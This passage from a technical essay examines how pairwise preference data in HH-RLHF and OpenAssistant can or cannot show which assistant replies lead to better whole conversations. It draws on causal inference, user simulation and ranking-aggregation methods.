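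Knox and colleagues find the mistake fairly harmless under some conditions, while Marklund and colleagues find it disastrous. The difference comes from the history offset, an amount added to the scores that depends only on the history. An exact advantage subtracts the value of the current history, so an agent gains nothing by staying in a promising position. The scores in the three-state example do not subtract that value. Comparisons between sibling replies fit both kinds of score equally well, because sibling replies share the same history.

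Knox and colleagues tested the harmless case in 90 small grid worlds. They shifted the learned scores so that the best action in every position scored zero. Adding up the scores over a whole task then gave the same performance as choosing the best-scoring action at each step. They still advise against making this shift routinely, because it could change the best behavior if people had judged by immediate rewards.

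All of this assumes that raters correctly predict what will happen later. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, drop that assumption and let v be the rater's own estimate, which may be wrong. Suppose a worker picks draft A because they mistakenly believe the assistant would ignore the answer to question B. A developer who assumed accurate foresight would conclude that the worker dislikes being asked. With separate estimates of r and v, the developer could attribute the choice to the mistaken belief instead.

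Marklund and Van Roy prove that preferences between stretches of behavior can separate r from v, but the proof relies on preferences between stretches of any length, including one that contains a situation but no action. Comparing a reply and the situation that follows it with that situation alone would isolate the worth of the reply. Every pair in HH-RLHF has exactly one reply on each side, so r and v always appear as a sum.

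### Recovering rewards from chained choices

Chained choices contain more information than isolated pairs, because later picks show what the rater wanted once the conversation had moved on. Economists use *dynamic discrete choice* models to analyze sequences of this kind. Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, adapt the approach to learning from human choices. Their model makes the chance of an action proportional to exp(Q), where

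Q(h, a) = r(h, a) + γ × (expected value of the next history)

The value of a history is the average Q of the actions the person would take there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the person gives to later rewards. Later rewards don't count at γ = 0, which is the immediate reading, and they count in full at γ = 1.

The method has three steps:

1. Find the Q values that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is the same kind of fit that produces a reward model.
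2. Use those Q values to estimate what the next history is worth, multiply by γ and subtract the result from Q. Fit a reward function to what remains.
3. Use the rewards to plan the best behavior, marking down actions for which there is little data.

In the letter example, the 73% gives draft A a lead of 1 in Q. Suppose later choices imply that the history after draft A is worth 1.5 more than the history after question B. Step 2 then gives:

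| γ | Amount subtracted | Draft A's immediate advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The choice of γ determines whether draft A or question B counts as the better reply in itself. The method requires γ as an input, so a developer would have to know how far ahead the rater looked before using the method to infer what the rater liked.

The method must also handle the history offset. Li and colleagues note that adding a constant to Q leaves the choices unchanged, so they assume that one action has a Q of zero in every situation. In a conversation, that action might be a flat refusal. A refusal after the correction would then have to be worth as much as a refusal at the start, counting everything that follows each one.

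That assumption is probably false, but with γ = 1 the method can still find the best plan. Suppose a refusal after the correction is really worth 2. The method then makes draft A's immediate reward 2 points too high and the rewards of the replies to the correction 2 points too low, and these errors cancel over the conversation. With γ = 0, only the rewards of the replies to the correction are wrong, so nothing cancels the error. Forward-looking choices can therefore help compare histories in a way that immediate choices can't.

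The remaining assumptions are harder to meet with HH-RLHF:

- **Coverage.** The data must include enough of the situations that the best behavior would lead to. HH-RLHF has no choices after a rejected reply, so the 1.5 in the example would have to come from another source.
- **A known form.** The true rewards and Q values must belong to the family of functions that the developer fits. For their main guarantee, Li and colleagues also assume that the expected value of the next situation is a simple weighted sum of known features.
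- **One decision-maker.** The model describes a single person's choices, while HH-RLHF combines those of many workers.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as the chain gets longer, because the upper limit on the error includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of choices. This factor is about 55 for four choices and 22,000 for ten. Actual errors could be much smaller, but the work is theoretical and doesn't test the method on raters.

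### Which reading fits the HH-RLHF instructions

The basic instructions for the helpfulness task best fit the immediate reading, since a worker can follow them without thinking about the next turn. The longer guidance suggests the forward-looking reading, because it has workers credit questions whose answers will help later. It also has them consider whether a reply was a thoughtful attempt to help, which is similar to the question about better decision-making that had little effect on participants in the van experiment.

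A worker who followed the guidance closely might use both readings in the same comparison. Draft A tries to help directly, so the worker could judge it as it stands. Question B is useful only for what comes after it, so the worker would have to judge it by how they expect the conversation to continue. The difference between the two scores would then be the gap between A's immediate value and the expected value of the conversation after B.

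The guidance also gave workers a reason to consider how their choices would train the assistant. Bai and colleagues told them not to "reward" it for false statements, and explained that a near-neutral choice between two bad replies would help avoid teaching it bad behavior. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their judgments when they believed they were training a system, sometimes against their own preferences. A worker might reject draft A because they think assistants shouldn't guess about family quarrels, even if the draft would have been fine for this user. Neither reading covers such a choice, which is made for the sake of future users.

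Red-team workers are also told to judge the replies on the screen, this time by picking the more harmful one. But their goal is to make the assistant behave badly at some point in the conversation, and a mildly harmful reply that lets them continue with the subject may serve that goal better than a rude one that ends it. Workers who planned their attacks over several turns had a good reason to consider later turns when choosing. The dataset doesn't record workers' reasons, so a researcher can't tell which choices took later turns into account.

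## Why the rejected reply's future stays unknown

HH-RLHF contains no conversation that continues from a reply the worker rejected, and written reasons for each choice would not fill that gap. In the example of the letter to a sister, nobody answered question B, so we don't know what the user would have written back or how the assistant would have used the answer. This gap is harder to ignore than a few survey forms lost at random, because the choice a researcher wants to evaluate also determines which branch is missing.

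### Two possible outcomes, one of them observed

Statisticians describe this situation with *potential outcomes*. As Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets it out, a unit u, such as a patient or a pupil, could receive either of two treatments, t or c. It therefore has two potential outcomes, Y_t(u) under t and Y_c(u) under c, and the effect of t on that unit is

Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

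Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In one of Holland's examples, a fourth grader takes a test after a year on either a new arithmetic program or the standard one, but can't spend the same year on both.

In a conversation, the unit is one user at the point where two possible replies diverge, and the treatments are those replies. The outcome is how well the conversation turns out by a chosen standard, such as whether the user ends up with a letter that fits. A researcher can restore the history and have the assistant ask question B, but the user has by then read draft A, noticed what was wrong with it and explained the quarrel once. Their answer therefore doesn't show how they would have responded if the assistant had asked question B first.

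Holland describes two ways around the problem. A scientist can assume that units or occasions are alike, so that one can stand in for another. We do this when we flick a light switch on and off and conclude that it controls the light. Or the scientist can estimate an average effect, rather than an individual one, from different people who received different treatments. Both approaches depend on assumptions that usually can't be tested.

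### Positivity

The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives three conditions for estimating an average effect when nobody assigned the treatments at random:

- **Consistency.** The treatments are defined precisely enough that the outcomes in the data are outcomes of the treatments in question.
- **Exchangeability.** Among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who got one treatment would have done as well on average, under either treatment, as those who got the other.
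- **Positivity.** For every combination of those characteristics, each treatment had some chance of being used.

The textbook illustrates positivity with heart transplants. If doctors give a transplant to every patient in critical condition, the data contain no information about how such patients do without one. Data on ten times as many patients would not help, because every new patient in critical condition would get a transplant too.

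HH-RLHF has an equally strict rule. Once a worker picks draft A, the conversation continues from draft A with probability 1 and from question B with probability 0. Whether this rule prevents a valid comparison depends on why workers make their picks, since positivity is required only for the characteristics that make people exchangeable. If workers facing the same two replies choose arbitrarily, a researcher can compare those who picked A with those who picked B without adjusting for the pick. But if the pick reflects something about the worker that also affects the rest of the conversation, the researcher has to compare workers who are alike in that respect, and there may be none who picked B.

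Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish deterministic from stochastic positivity. A violation is deterministic if an option could not have occurred, and stochastic if it could have but happens to be missing from the sample. More data can fill only stochastic gaps. Within a single HH-RLHF conversation, the gap after the rejected reply is deterministic.

### Two worlds with the same records

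In an invented example, reply A is worth 2 points when the rater sees it, reply B is worth 1, and A's continuation is worth 3. The two worlds below differ only in what would have followed B. For now, the example assumes that raters always pick the reply they score higher and that a researcher can score any recorded conversation without error.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A when seen | 2 | 2 |
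| A's continuation | 3 | 3 |
| **A's total** | **5** | **5** |
| B when seen | 1 | 1 |
| B's continuation | 1 | 6 |
| **B's total** | **2** | **7** |
| Pick on the immediate reading | A | A |
| Pick on the forward-looking reading | A | B |

Raters who judge only what they see compare A's 2 points with B's 1 and pick A in both worlds. The conversation then continues from A, and the rest of it is worth 3 points in both. The records are therefore identical, however many raters take part, even though A is the better opening by 3 points in World 1 and the worse one by 2 in World 2. *Causal Inference* calls an effect nonidentifiable when the same data fit several values of it. If B's continuation is worth x points, A's advantage is 5 − (1 + x), or 4 − x. Even if the researcher knew that every continuation is worth between 0 and 10 points, A's advantage could be anything from +4 to −6.

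Forward-looking raters compare the totals, so they pick A in World 1 and B in World 2, and the records differ. The extra information comes from the raters' forecasts, because nobody in World 1 saw what followed B. If a forward-looking rater in World 2 wrongly expected B's continuation to be worth 1, they would pick A, and the records would match again. To conclude from the pick that A led to the better conversation, a researcher has to assume that raters considered the continuation and predicted it correctly, and the picks and transcripts can't confirm either assumption.

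### Why later picks don't settle the first one

In World 2, a rater who always takes the better-looking reply ends up with 5 points when 7 were available. So choosing the preferred reply at each turn may not produce the preferred conversation. Wu and colleagues make the same point about an assistant helping with an article. The user might approve of a good introduction and then a good list of conclusions, but the finished article could still be incoherent.

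Later picks don't count as support for an earlier one. Suppose the user picks draft A over question B, then clearly prefers one reply at each of the next two turns. Both replies in each of those later comparisons have draft A in their history. If the chosen reply wins by 1 point at all three turns, the margins sum to 3 in both worlds, but they are margins over three different rejected replies, and only one of those is question B.

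Adding up results from individual turns can mislead, as Smith and colleagues found when they compared a chatbot trained on dialogue with an untrained one. The trained chatbot won more of the turns, excluding the opening one, in 93% of conversations. Workers who chose between whole conversations preferred it only 70% of the time, although they did a different task from the workers who judged turns. In another task, workers rated every reply and then the whole chat, and the ratings of later replies predicted the final rating more strongly. An unweighted sum over turns would therefore be a doubtful measure of a conversation even if the datasets recorded every branch.

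### Similar conversations as substitutes

Real raters are less consistent than the ones in the table. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 1 point gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, so about 27 of every 100 immediate raters would pick B and continue from it. Their conversations would show whether B's continuation was worth 1 or 6. This objection defeats the strict version of the two-world argument wherever many people face the same divergence.

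Two conversations in HH-RLHF almost never match, because workers type whatever they like and the model would generate new replies even to identical requests. Medical researchers have the same problem with data that varies far less. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* describes a study in which Gottesman and colleagues searched the records of 3,855 patients for the best way to treat sepsis. The effective sample size for the treatment plan they found was only a few dozen, because each further decision reduces the number of patients whose treatment matches a given plan. A conversation with four choices has the same difficulty, and its equivalent of a treatment is a passage of text that may never occur again.

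A researcher could get more matches by grouping replies, such as treating all drafts as one treatment and all clarifying questions as another, but this could violate consistency. *Causal Inference* describes two hypothetical trials of the same operation with identical protocols. In one, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients and almost nobody dies. In the other, surgeons are assigned without regard to patients' risk, and many more die. The results differ because "the operation" covers several treatments with different effects. Similarly, "a clarifying question" covers both a question about who said the harsh words and a needless request for a description of somebody's pets.

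Suppose these obstacles disappear, and 200 users send the same request and see the same two replies. Half have had a simple quarrel and half a tangled one, but nobody mentions this in the first message. The numbers are again invented:

| Quarrel | Pick | Users | Letters that fit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Draft A | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| Simple | Question B | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Tangled | Draft A | 20 | 4 | 20% |
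| Tangled | Question B | 80 | 32 | 40% |

Question B leads to a letter that fits more often than draft A does for both kinds of quarrel. Yet 68 of the 100 users who picked A got a letter that fits, compared with 50 of the 100 who picked B, because people with simple quarrels tended to pick A. If all 200 had continued from A, 50% would have got a letter that fits, compared with 65% if all had continued from B.

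A researcher who knew whether each quarrel was simple or tangled could correct for the difference by working out each reply's success separately for the two kinds and then averaging. The users knew the kind of quarrel when they picked, but the researcher learns it only if it comes up later. Whether it comes up may depend on the reply, since users are more likely to describe a quarrel if the assistant asks about it. The researcher also can't test whether the correction is complete because, as the textbook explains, that would require knowing how the people who took one option would have done with the other.

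### Near-ties as coin tosses

Some picks may be random. A worker who can't tell two replies apart still has to pick one, and if the pick is unrelated to the worker's circumstances, workers who picked one reply should be similar on average to those who picked the other. This also holds for workers who always press the left button when undecided, provided the interface shuffles the replies. Near-ties are attractive because the researcher wouldn't need to know anything about those circumstances.

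The public dataset lacks the comparisons this method needs most, because Bai and colleagues removed those with the weakest preference. The original files would be more useful if they still exist.

A reward model could be used to find remaining pairs whose replies have nearly equal scores, but equal scores mean that raters are evenly split as a group, which can happen even when no individual is undecided. In the table above, 100 of the 200 users picked each reply. A reward model given only the opening request would score the replies as tied, even though the users had strong reasons for their picks and comparing their results gets the direction of the difference wrong.

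Even genuine near-ties would let a researcher estimate the effect of choosing one reply over the other only when the two look equally good. A draft and a question often don't, so the researcher would have to assume that the effect is similar when raters clearly prefer one.

### Simulating the missing branch

A language model can also fill the gap by playing the user, answering question B and continuing the conversation. Wu and colleagues do this for candidate replies during training and connect their method to estimating causal effects. They score each simulated conversation on task success and a language model's rating of the interaction, with a penalty for length.

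The gains from later labeling in the study by Zhang and colleagues suggest that such simulations can add information that immediate preferences lack. Training with a reward model based on 3.8 million single-turn preferences did not improve one of their models.

In both studies, the simulated user had information about what the person wanted. HH-RLHF doesn't record the worker's goal, though a simulator could take details from the branch that happened. After draft A, for example, the user revealed that the sister had said the harsh words. The simulator would have to guess everything else, including whether this user would have answered question B.

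Recent tests suggest that such guesses are often too optimistic. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customers in the same 165 benchmark tasks, in which an AI agent handles airline bookings and shop orders. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index from 0 to 100 that combines behavior, task outcomes and ratings of the agent. Separate groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7.

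The simulated customers gave complete information early and rarely seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course, while people tended to push back. This made the tasks easier, and the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, so newer models may not solve the problem. Four models trained to simulate users or behave like people scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

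A simulator's errors probably would not cancel when a researcher compared A with B, because they would differ between the two branches. A simulated user with endless patience makes question B look better than it is, while one who responds to a bad draft with a calm and complete correction makes draft A look too easy to repair. In the two-world example, the simulation would have to be accurate enough to show whether B's continuation is worth 1 or 6, and an error of a few points would change which reply scored higher.

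Customer service differs from writing a letter, but *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real and simulated users in coding and writing tasks, across 24 simulators. Combining simulators with complementary strengths was a first step toward closing it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) criticizes earlier tests for treating excessive agreeableness as a matter of communication and for using role-playing people as the standard, and instead compares simulated users with real purchase outcomes. For the letter, too, whether the user gives up matters more than the tone of the messages.

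Researchers could partly check a simulator on HH-RLHF by simulating what followed the chosen replies and comparing the results with what workers actually wrote. That would test the simulator only on branches that workers wanted to follow. Simulation may still be good enough for training. People who tested Wu and colleagues' assistant were more satisfied with it, which requires the simulator to be roughly right about which kinds of reply lead to good results. Finding out what one particular user would have done after question B is much harder.

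### Letting chance choose the continuation

Choosing at random which reply the conversation continues from would supply the missing information. A worker would compare A and B as in HH-RLHF and record a preference, but a coin toss would decide which reply enters the history. At the end, the whole conversation would get a score, either from the worker or from some other measure. Conversations that continued from B would average 2 points in World 1 and 7 in World 2, regardless of which reply raters tend to prefer.

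The coin toss makes the groups exchangeable because it is unrelated to the users' circumstances. In the example with 200 users, about 50 with each kind of quarrel would continue from each reply. About half of those who got the draft would end up with a letter that fits, compared with about 65% of those who got the question. This comparison would be correct even if the researcher didn't know who had a tangled quarrel.

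The toss can be biased as long as its odds are known. To avoid annoying workers, a developer could continue from the preferred reply three times out of four. In the analysis, each conversation that continued from a rejected reply would then count four times, and each that continued from a preferred reply one and a third times, to correct for the unequal odds. *Causal Inference* calls this inverse probability weighting.

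Medical researchers study treatments that unfold in stages with *sequential multiple assignment randomized trials*, or SMARTs, which randomly assign patients more than once. *Adaptive randomization methods for sequential multiple assignment randomized trials* describes one for cancer pain. The researchers randomly assigned patients to either five sessions of training in coping skills or only one. They then checked whose pain had fallen by 30% and randomly assigned patients again, between options that depended on their first treatment and how they had responded.

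Repeating the randomization matters because, as *A case study of SMART attributes* points out, a trial that studies only one decision can't detect delayed effects or interactions between treatments. A clarifying question is likely to interact with the next reply, since the user's answer is useful only if the assistant acts on it. Randomizing only the opening reply would show how well question B works given what the assistant usually does next. Also randomizing the next reply, between a letter based on the user's answer and another question, would show how much B's value depends on that reply.

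Each random assignment divides the participants into smaller groups. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing trial designs for digital health programs, gives an example with 400 people and two initial treatments. Half the participants don't respond and are randomly assigned to one of two further treatments, which leaves about 50 people on each of the four paths for non-responders. All 400 still count toward the comparison of the initial treatments, so a researcher who cares only about the opening reply doesn't need large numbers on every path.

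Continuing from a rejected reply could itself change the conversation. A worker who rejects question B and is then asked to answer it may do so impatiently. Researchers could measure this effect by showing only one reply, with no comparison, in a random share of conversations.

Zhang and colleagues instead propose having real raters do the later labeling that they tried with simulated users. Each rater would experience several branches, much as each patient in a crossover trial tries both treatments in turn. Crossover trials work best when nothing carries over from one treatment to the next. Someone who has explained a quarrel to an assistant once will probably explain it better the second time, so the order of the branches should at least be random.

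Dialogue researchers have already used random continuation, but for another purpose. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) built *MultiTalk* from 120 everyday situations, such as two strangers on the metro who notice they are reading the same book. At each turn, one person wrote ten replies to the conversation so far. The researchers chose three at random and continued from those, for up to six turns. The dataset contains more than 320,000 sentences, and a reply's chance of having a continuation did not depend on how good it looked.

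With such data, a researcher can study how a reply affects what comes next, and Dou and colleagues trained a model to write replies that would draw a particular emotion from the listener. But people wrote both sides of these conversations, and nobody recorded which replies or branches people preferred, so the dataset can't be used to test whether the replies people like lead to the conversations they like.

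*InterMT* (2025) is closer to an assistant's work, with questions and answers that combine text and images, and it also continues from several replies at each turn. But it keeps only two to four replies from a pool of ten or more, selected for relevance and quality, so the replies that looked worse still have no continuation. Apparently nobody has yet published a dialogue study that records a rater's preference and then chooses at random which reply the conversation follows.

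## How OpenAssistant builds and ranks message trees

OpenAssistant's volunteers can continue a conversation from sibling replies, so its records can include a continuation of the reply that raters liked less, which HH-RLHF never has. Whether this branch can be compared fairly with the one that follows the preferred reply depends on how the project chose which replies to continue and on what its volunteers were judging.

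### One message per volunteer

OpenAssistant collected its data through a website that divided the work into small tasks. A volunteer could write an opening request, reply as the assistant, reply as the user, label a message, or rank several replies to one message. Volunteers chose a type of task or let the site pick one based on what the project needed. More than 13,000 people completed over 625,000 tasks, and others could continue a conversation after a volunteer left.

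The drawback is that nobody has to hold a conversation from start to finish. OpenAssistant's *Data Collection MVP*, a set of pre-launch planning slides, describes the user as a participant with a task in mind, who may later clarify it or change their mind. On the website, that task passes from one volunteer to the next. In the example of the letter to a sister, whoever writes the user's reply to draft A has to invent the quarrel.

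Volunteers get different instructions for the two roles. Those who play the assistant should be accurate, polite and concise. They should ask for clarification when a request is unclear, and should not answer if the answer could conflict with another interpretation. By those rules, question B is probably the better reply, because draft A guesses who was at fault. For the user role, Kilcher and colleagues cared more about variety than quality. A volunteer may ask a follow-up question, alter the original request or change the subject.

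The website also gave volunteers more points for assistant replies that other people later ranked highly, and a progress bar under the text box encouraged longer messages. A clarifying question is short, so the bar favors draft A.

### From an opening request to a finished tree

Writing opening requests was so popular that the site uses a lottery to choose which ones to develop. Several volunteers then review each chosen request. If they find spam or unsuitable content, the tree ends there. Otherwise, the site hands out tasks until the tree reaches its target size. Moderators can stop a tree at any time.

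Kilcher and colleagues published the settings in force when they wrote their paper, including these:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Most replies to any one message | 2 |
| User replies to each assistant reply | 1 |
| Maximum depth of the tree | 5 |
| Target number of messages | 9 |
| Reviews of each reply | 3 |
| Rankings each reply must take part in | 3 |

The most even tree that fits these numbers has 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 messages:

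```
Request for help with a letter
├── Draft A
│   └── User's follow-up to A
│       ├── Reply A1
│       └── Reply A2
└── Question B
    └── User's follow-up to B
        ├── Reply B1
        └── Reply B2
```

Real trees often look different because the settings changed during the project, and even the published settings allow a lopsided tree with one long branch and one short one. The planning slides show two assistant replies, four user replies to them and five further assistant replies. But several of the earliest trees in the published data have three replies to the opening request.

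Kilcher and colleagues count 10,968 complete trees with 92,365 messages, an average of 8.4 per tree. The main file of the first release, which excludes spam and deleted messages, has 10,364 trees and 88,838 messages. The full collection has 66,497 trees, but 52,159 of them consist of a single request still in the lottery.

A second release, described in OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, covers everything collected up to November 5, 2023. It has the same structure as the first and contains 13,854 complete trees with 135,174 messages, or about 9.8 per tree. LAION, the organization that hosts the project's code and documentation, calls this the final published dataset.

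### Whether low-ranked replies get continuations

If volunteers ranked the replies first and continued only the winners, OpenAssistant would have the same gap as HH-RLHF. The project's documents are not quite consistent about when ranking happens. In the main text of their paper, Kilcher and colleagues list ranking among the tasks volunteers do while a tree is growing, but their appendix mentions a separate ranking state and a backlog of trees waiting to enter it.

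The other documents support the appendix. LAION's *Get Message Tree State*, a reference page for programmers, lists "growing" and "ranking" as separate states, followed by states for scoring and export. The second release lists 3,102 trees as growing and 20 as ranking. LAION's *Introduction to Open Assistant for developers* describes ranking as a second step that uses conversations volunteers have already written. A tree therefore most likely stops growing before anyone ranks its replies, which would mean the ranks can't affect which replies get a continuation.

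While a tree grows, the site gives priority to reply tasks for messages with fewer than two replies, regardless of how good those messages are.

The published trees fit this account. Five of the first seven trees in the first release's training split continue to a second assistant turn. Volunteers continued that far from the lowest-ranked opening reply in all five, but from the top-ranked one in only three. Seven trees are too few to show that bad replies get more attention than good ones, but a branch can clearly continue after a low-ranked reply.

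One of the seven starts with a request to explain contrastive learning, a machine-learning technique, in simple terms. The lowest-ranked reply is an unrelated line about writing a letter to introduce Jeff Bezos to a customer. The next volunteer, playing the user, objects that this has nothing to do with the question and asks it again. In HH-RLHF, a helpfulness worker would almost certainly have picked the other reply, so the dataset would contain no reaction to this one.

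Quality does affect which branches survive, because reviewers can reject a reply, and deleting a message also removes everything after it. Volunteers can also skip a reply task, and if more than 25 skip the same message, the site halts the tree. A comparison between branches therefore covers only opening replies that passed review, although the line about Jeff Bezos suggests that the review was not strict.

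Besides the extra branch, the tree has the advantage that the volunteer who continues from draft A, unlike an HH-RLHF worker, didn't choose it over question B. Volunteers can skip tasks they dislike, so the assignment isn't fully random, but it is much closer to random than a rater's own choice.

### Merging several rankings into one

Volunteers rank replies by dragging them into order. They see the conversation up to the user's message, with the replies underneath, but not anything other volunteers have already written after those replies.

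Since people disagree, Kilcher and colleagues collect several rankings and merge them with a variant of *ranked pairs*, a voting method that Tideman published in 1987. It works as follows:

1. For every pair of replies, count how many rankers put one above the other.
2. Sort the winning sides of these pairs from the largest count to the smallest.
3. Accept the results one at a time in that order, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted.
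4. Read the final order off the accepted results.

Suppose the request for a letter also drew a reply C, which advises the user to phone the sister instead. Kilcher and colleagues give an example with three rankers. Two rank the replies A, B, C, and one ranks them B, A, C. All three put both A and B above C, and two put A above B. These majority preferences don't conflict, so the merged order is A, B, C.

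The method matters more when the majorities form a loop. Imagine seven rankers, of whom three choose A, B, C, two choose B, C, A and two choose C, A, B:

| Result | For | Against | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| B above C | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| C above A | 4 | 3 | No, because A is already above B and B above C |

The merged order is again A, B, C, even though a majority preferred C to A, because the method drops the weakest of the three majorities.

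When exactly three rankers order three replies, every majority in a loop is two to one. Ranked pairs can't settle the loop by strength because the majorities are equal, so the order depends on how the software breaks ties. With only two replies there can be no loop, and the method amounts to a majority vote. The published settings allow two replies per message and require three rankings, so most merged ranks are probably majority votes.

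The merged order also doesn't show how much the rankers agreed. OpenAssistant (2023) defines the published rank as the combined preference among the replies to a message, with 0 for the most preferred. Draft A gets a 0 and question B a 1 whether the vote was three to none or two to one. This makes near-ties hard to find, as in HH-RLHF.

### Training a reward model on sibling replies

In LAION's *Data Schemas*, a ranking consists of one conversation history and a list of possible next messages, ordered from most to least preferred. This format cannot represent comparisons between replies with different histories.

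To train a reward model, Kilcher and colleagues break each ranking up into pairs. A message with K replies gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and the penalty for that message is the average over them:

loss = −(2 / (K(K − 1))) × Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the history, y_w the higher-ranked reply in a pair, y_l the lower-ranked one, and r the score. The function σ turns the difference between scores into a probability using the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model scores replies A, B and C at 1, 0 and −1, the penalties are 0.31 for A over B, 0.31 for B over C and 0.13 for A over C, an average of 0.25. Averaging prevents a message with many replies from counting more just because it produces more pairs.

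The nine-message tree produces three pairs: A with B, A1 with A2, and B1 with B2. The two replies in each pair share a history, so the history offset cancels, and the pairs can't determine the score of A1 relative to B1. Kilcher and colleagues sometimes add a term that keeps the scores from spreading too far apart. This term can bring the two branches' scores closer together, but it contains no information from the rankers.

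People wrote most of the replies in these pairs; models generated 8,576 of the 161,443 messages in the first release. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this is partly why reinforcement learning improved their assistants less uniformly than it had improved OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose reward model learned from rankings of a model's own replies. This matters for studying divergences because siblings differ the way two people's answers do, which may be quite unlike the way two attempts by one model differ.

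### Four conversations and six possible comparisons

The nine-message tree contains four complete conversations, which end in A1, A2, B1 and B2. These can form six pairs. Volunteers directly rank only A1 against A2 and B1 against B2, because the conversations in each of these pairs are identical until the last reply. A ranker who prefers A1 to A2 has effectively compared two whole conversations.

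The other four pairs take one conversation from each branch, and no ranking compares them. The rankers' preference for draft A over question B can't replace such a ranking, because they made that choice without seeing the continuations. If A1 beats A2 and B1 beats B2, six orders of the four conversations are possible. The best conversation starts with draft A in three of them and question B in the other three.

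Kilcher and colleagues trained one of their assistants only on the top-ranked threads. This is a sensible way to choose examples to imitate, because the top-ranked reply at each point is probably decent. But it does not show that the threads they kept were better as a whole than those they left out.

### Estimating which opening reply led to better exchanges

Volunteers also label individual messages, and these labels can be compared across branches. A volunteer sees a message with the conversation before it and rates its quality on a five-point scale. For an assistant reply, quality means how well it follows the project's guidelines, with accuracy and helpfulness first. The published data give the average rating on a scale from 0 to 1 and the number of raters. In OpenAssistant's sample record, one reply has a quality of 0.416 from three raters, which could mean that two chose the middle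 of the scale and one chose the point below it.

The scale is the same for every reply in every tree. In principle, therefore, it can put A1 and B1 side by side, which the rankings can't. The numbers below are invented:

| Quality label | Branch A (draft) | Branch B (question) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening reply | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| First reply to the follow-up | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Second reply to the follow-up | 0.50 | 1.00 |
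| Average of the two later replies | 0.50 | 0.875 |

The draft has the better opening label, but the replies after the question average 0.375 higher. A researcher who wants one figure for each branch has to decide how much the opening reply should count. If the opening reply and the later average count equally, the question leads by 0.69 to 0.63. The draft leads if the opening reply counts for more than 60% of the total. The data don't determine the right weight, so a careful analysis would report the later average separately.

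A single tree can't support a firm conclusion either way. Each later average in the table combines six ratings, three for each of two replies. If ratings of the same reply typically vary by one point on the scale, or 0.25, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.14. A gap of 0.375 is fairly large by comparison, but it could easily come from who wrote the four later replies, or from one follow-up being harder to answer than the other.

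Averaging over many trees reduces this kind of noise. For each tree where both branches continue, a researcher could subtract the lower-ranked branch's later average from the higher-ranked branch's. If these differences had a standard deviation of about 0.3, their mean over 2,000 trees would have a standard error below 0.01. A clearly positive mean would suggest that preferred replies also tend to lead to better replies later on, while a mean near zero would suggest that the first choice matters little for what follows, at least in the next turn or two.

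Apparently nobody has published such a comparison of sibling branches. The existing data would be enough, since OpenAssistant includes parent and message identifiers for rebuilding the trees.

### What quality labels miss

Another of the first seven trees shows why the result would need careful interpretation. The user asks for advice on taking up astrophotography. The top-ranked reply gives general advice, and the user then asks what equipment to buy and what it costs. The lowest-ranked reply jokingly recommends the most ridiculously large telescope the user can afford. In that branch, the user complains about the sarcasm and asks for a serious answer.

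The three later replies in the first branch have quality labels of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.83, an average of 0.78. The two in the joke's branch have 0.83 and 0.75, an average of 0.79. These averages don't show that the joke delayed the conversation. The user in the first branch was already discussing equipment when the user in the joke's branch had only just received an answer to the opening question. Raters judge each reply at its point in the conversation, so a good recovery from a bad start can get the highest rating. The opening labels, 0.83 for the advice and 0.50 for the joke, capture some of the difference. A researcher could also count how often users have to repeat or correct a request.

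The same tree shows that labels and ranks can conflict. Of the three replies about equipment, the rankers put the one with the highest quality label last. Different volunteers may have done the labeling and the ranking, and one rater changing a score by one point would account for the gap between 0.75 and 0.83.

The single user reply on each branch is a more serious limit, because it has to represent everything a user might have said. One volunteer might respond to draft A by writing that the sister said the harsh words, while another might respond to question B by describing an argument over money. The branches would then differ in both the quarrel and the assistant's opening reply. If the site assigns volunteers without regard to the reply, these differences should average out over many trees. They remain within each tree, however, so the data can't show what would have happened to a particular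 user. The design in the planning slides, with four user replies to two assistant replies, would have made it possible to separate the effect of a reply from the effect of one volunteer's follow-up.

The same volunteer can write both user and assistant messages in a tree. In a tree about monopsony, a market with a single buyer, one volunteer wrote the top-ranked explanation and then, as the user, asked the assistant to explain it to a dog. A few very active contributors also produced a large share of the dataset, so their habits may affect many trees. Of the 270 people who answered the project's survey, 89% identified as male, and the median age was 26.

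None of the labels describes a whole conversation. Nobody rated whether the exchange through draft A was worth the user's time, and usually there was no single user who could have. An average of message labels leaves out the effort of explaining the quarrel and any annoyance at being asked about it. It can help show which reply led to better later replies, but not which conversation a person would rather have had.

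The ranks are closest to judgments of each reply as an immediate response to the previous message. LAION's *Ranking assistant replies* tells volunteers that a reply must first fulfill the request in that message and be factually correct. The full guidelines give some credit for foresight by favoring clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous, but they don't ask rankers to predict the rest of the conversation. If lower-ranked questions often led to better exchanges than higher-ranked drafts, that wouldn't mean the rankers were bad at forecasting, because their task was to judge the replies themselves.

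## How earlier choices determine which later turns are judged

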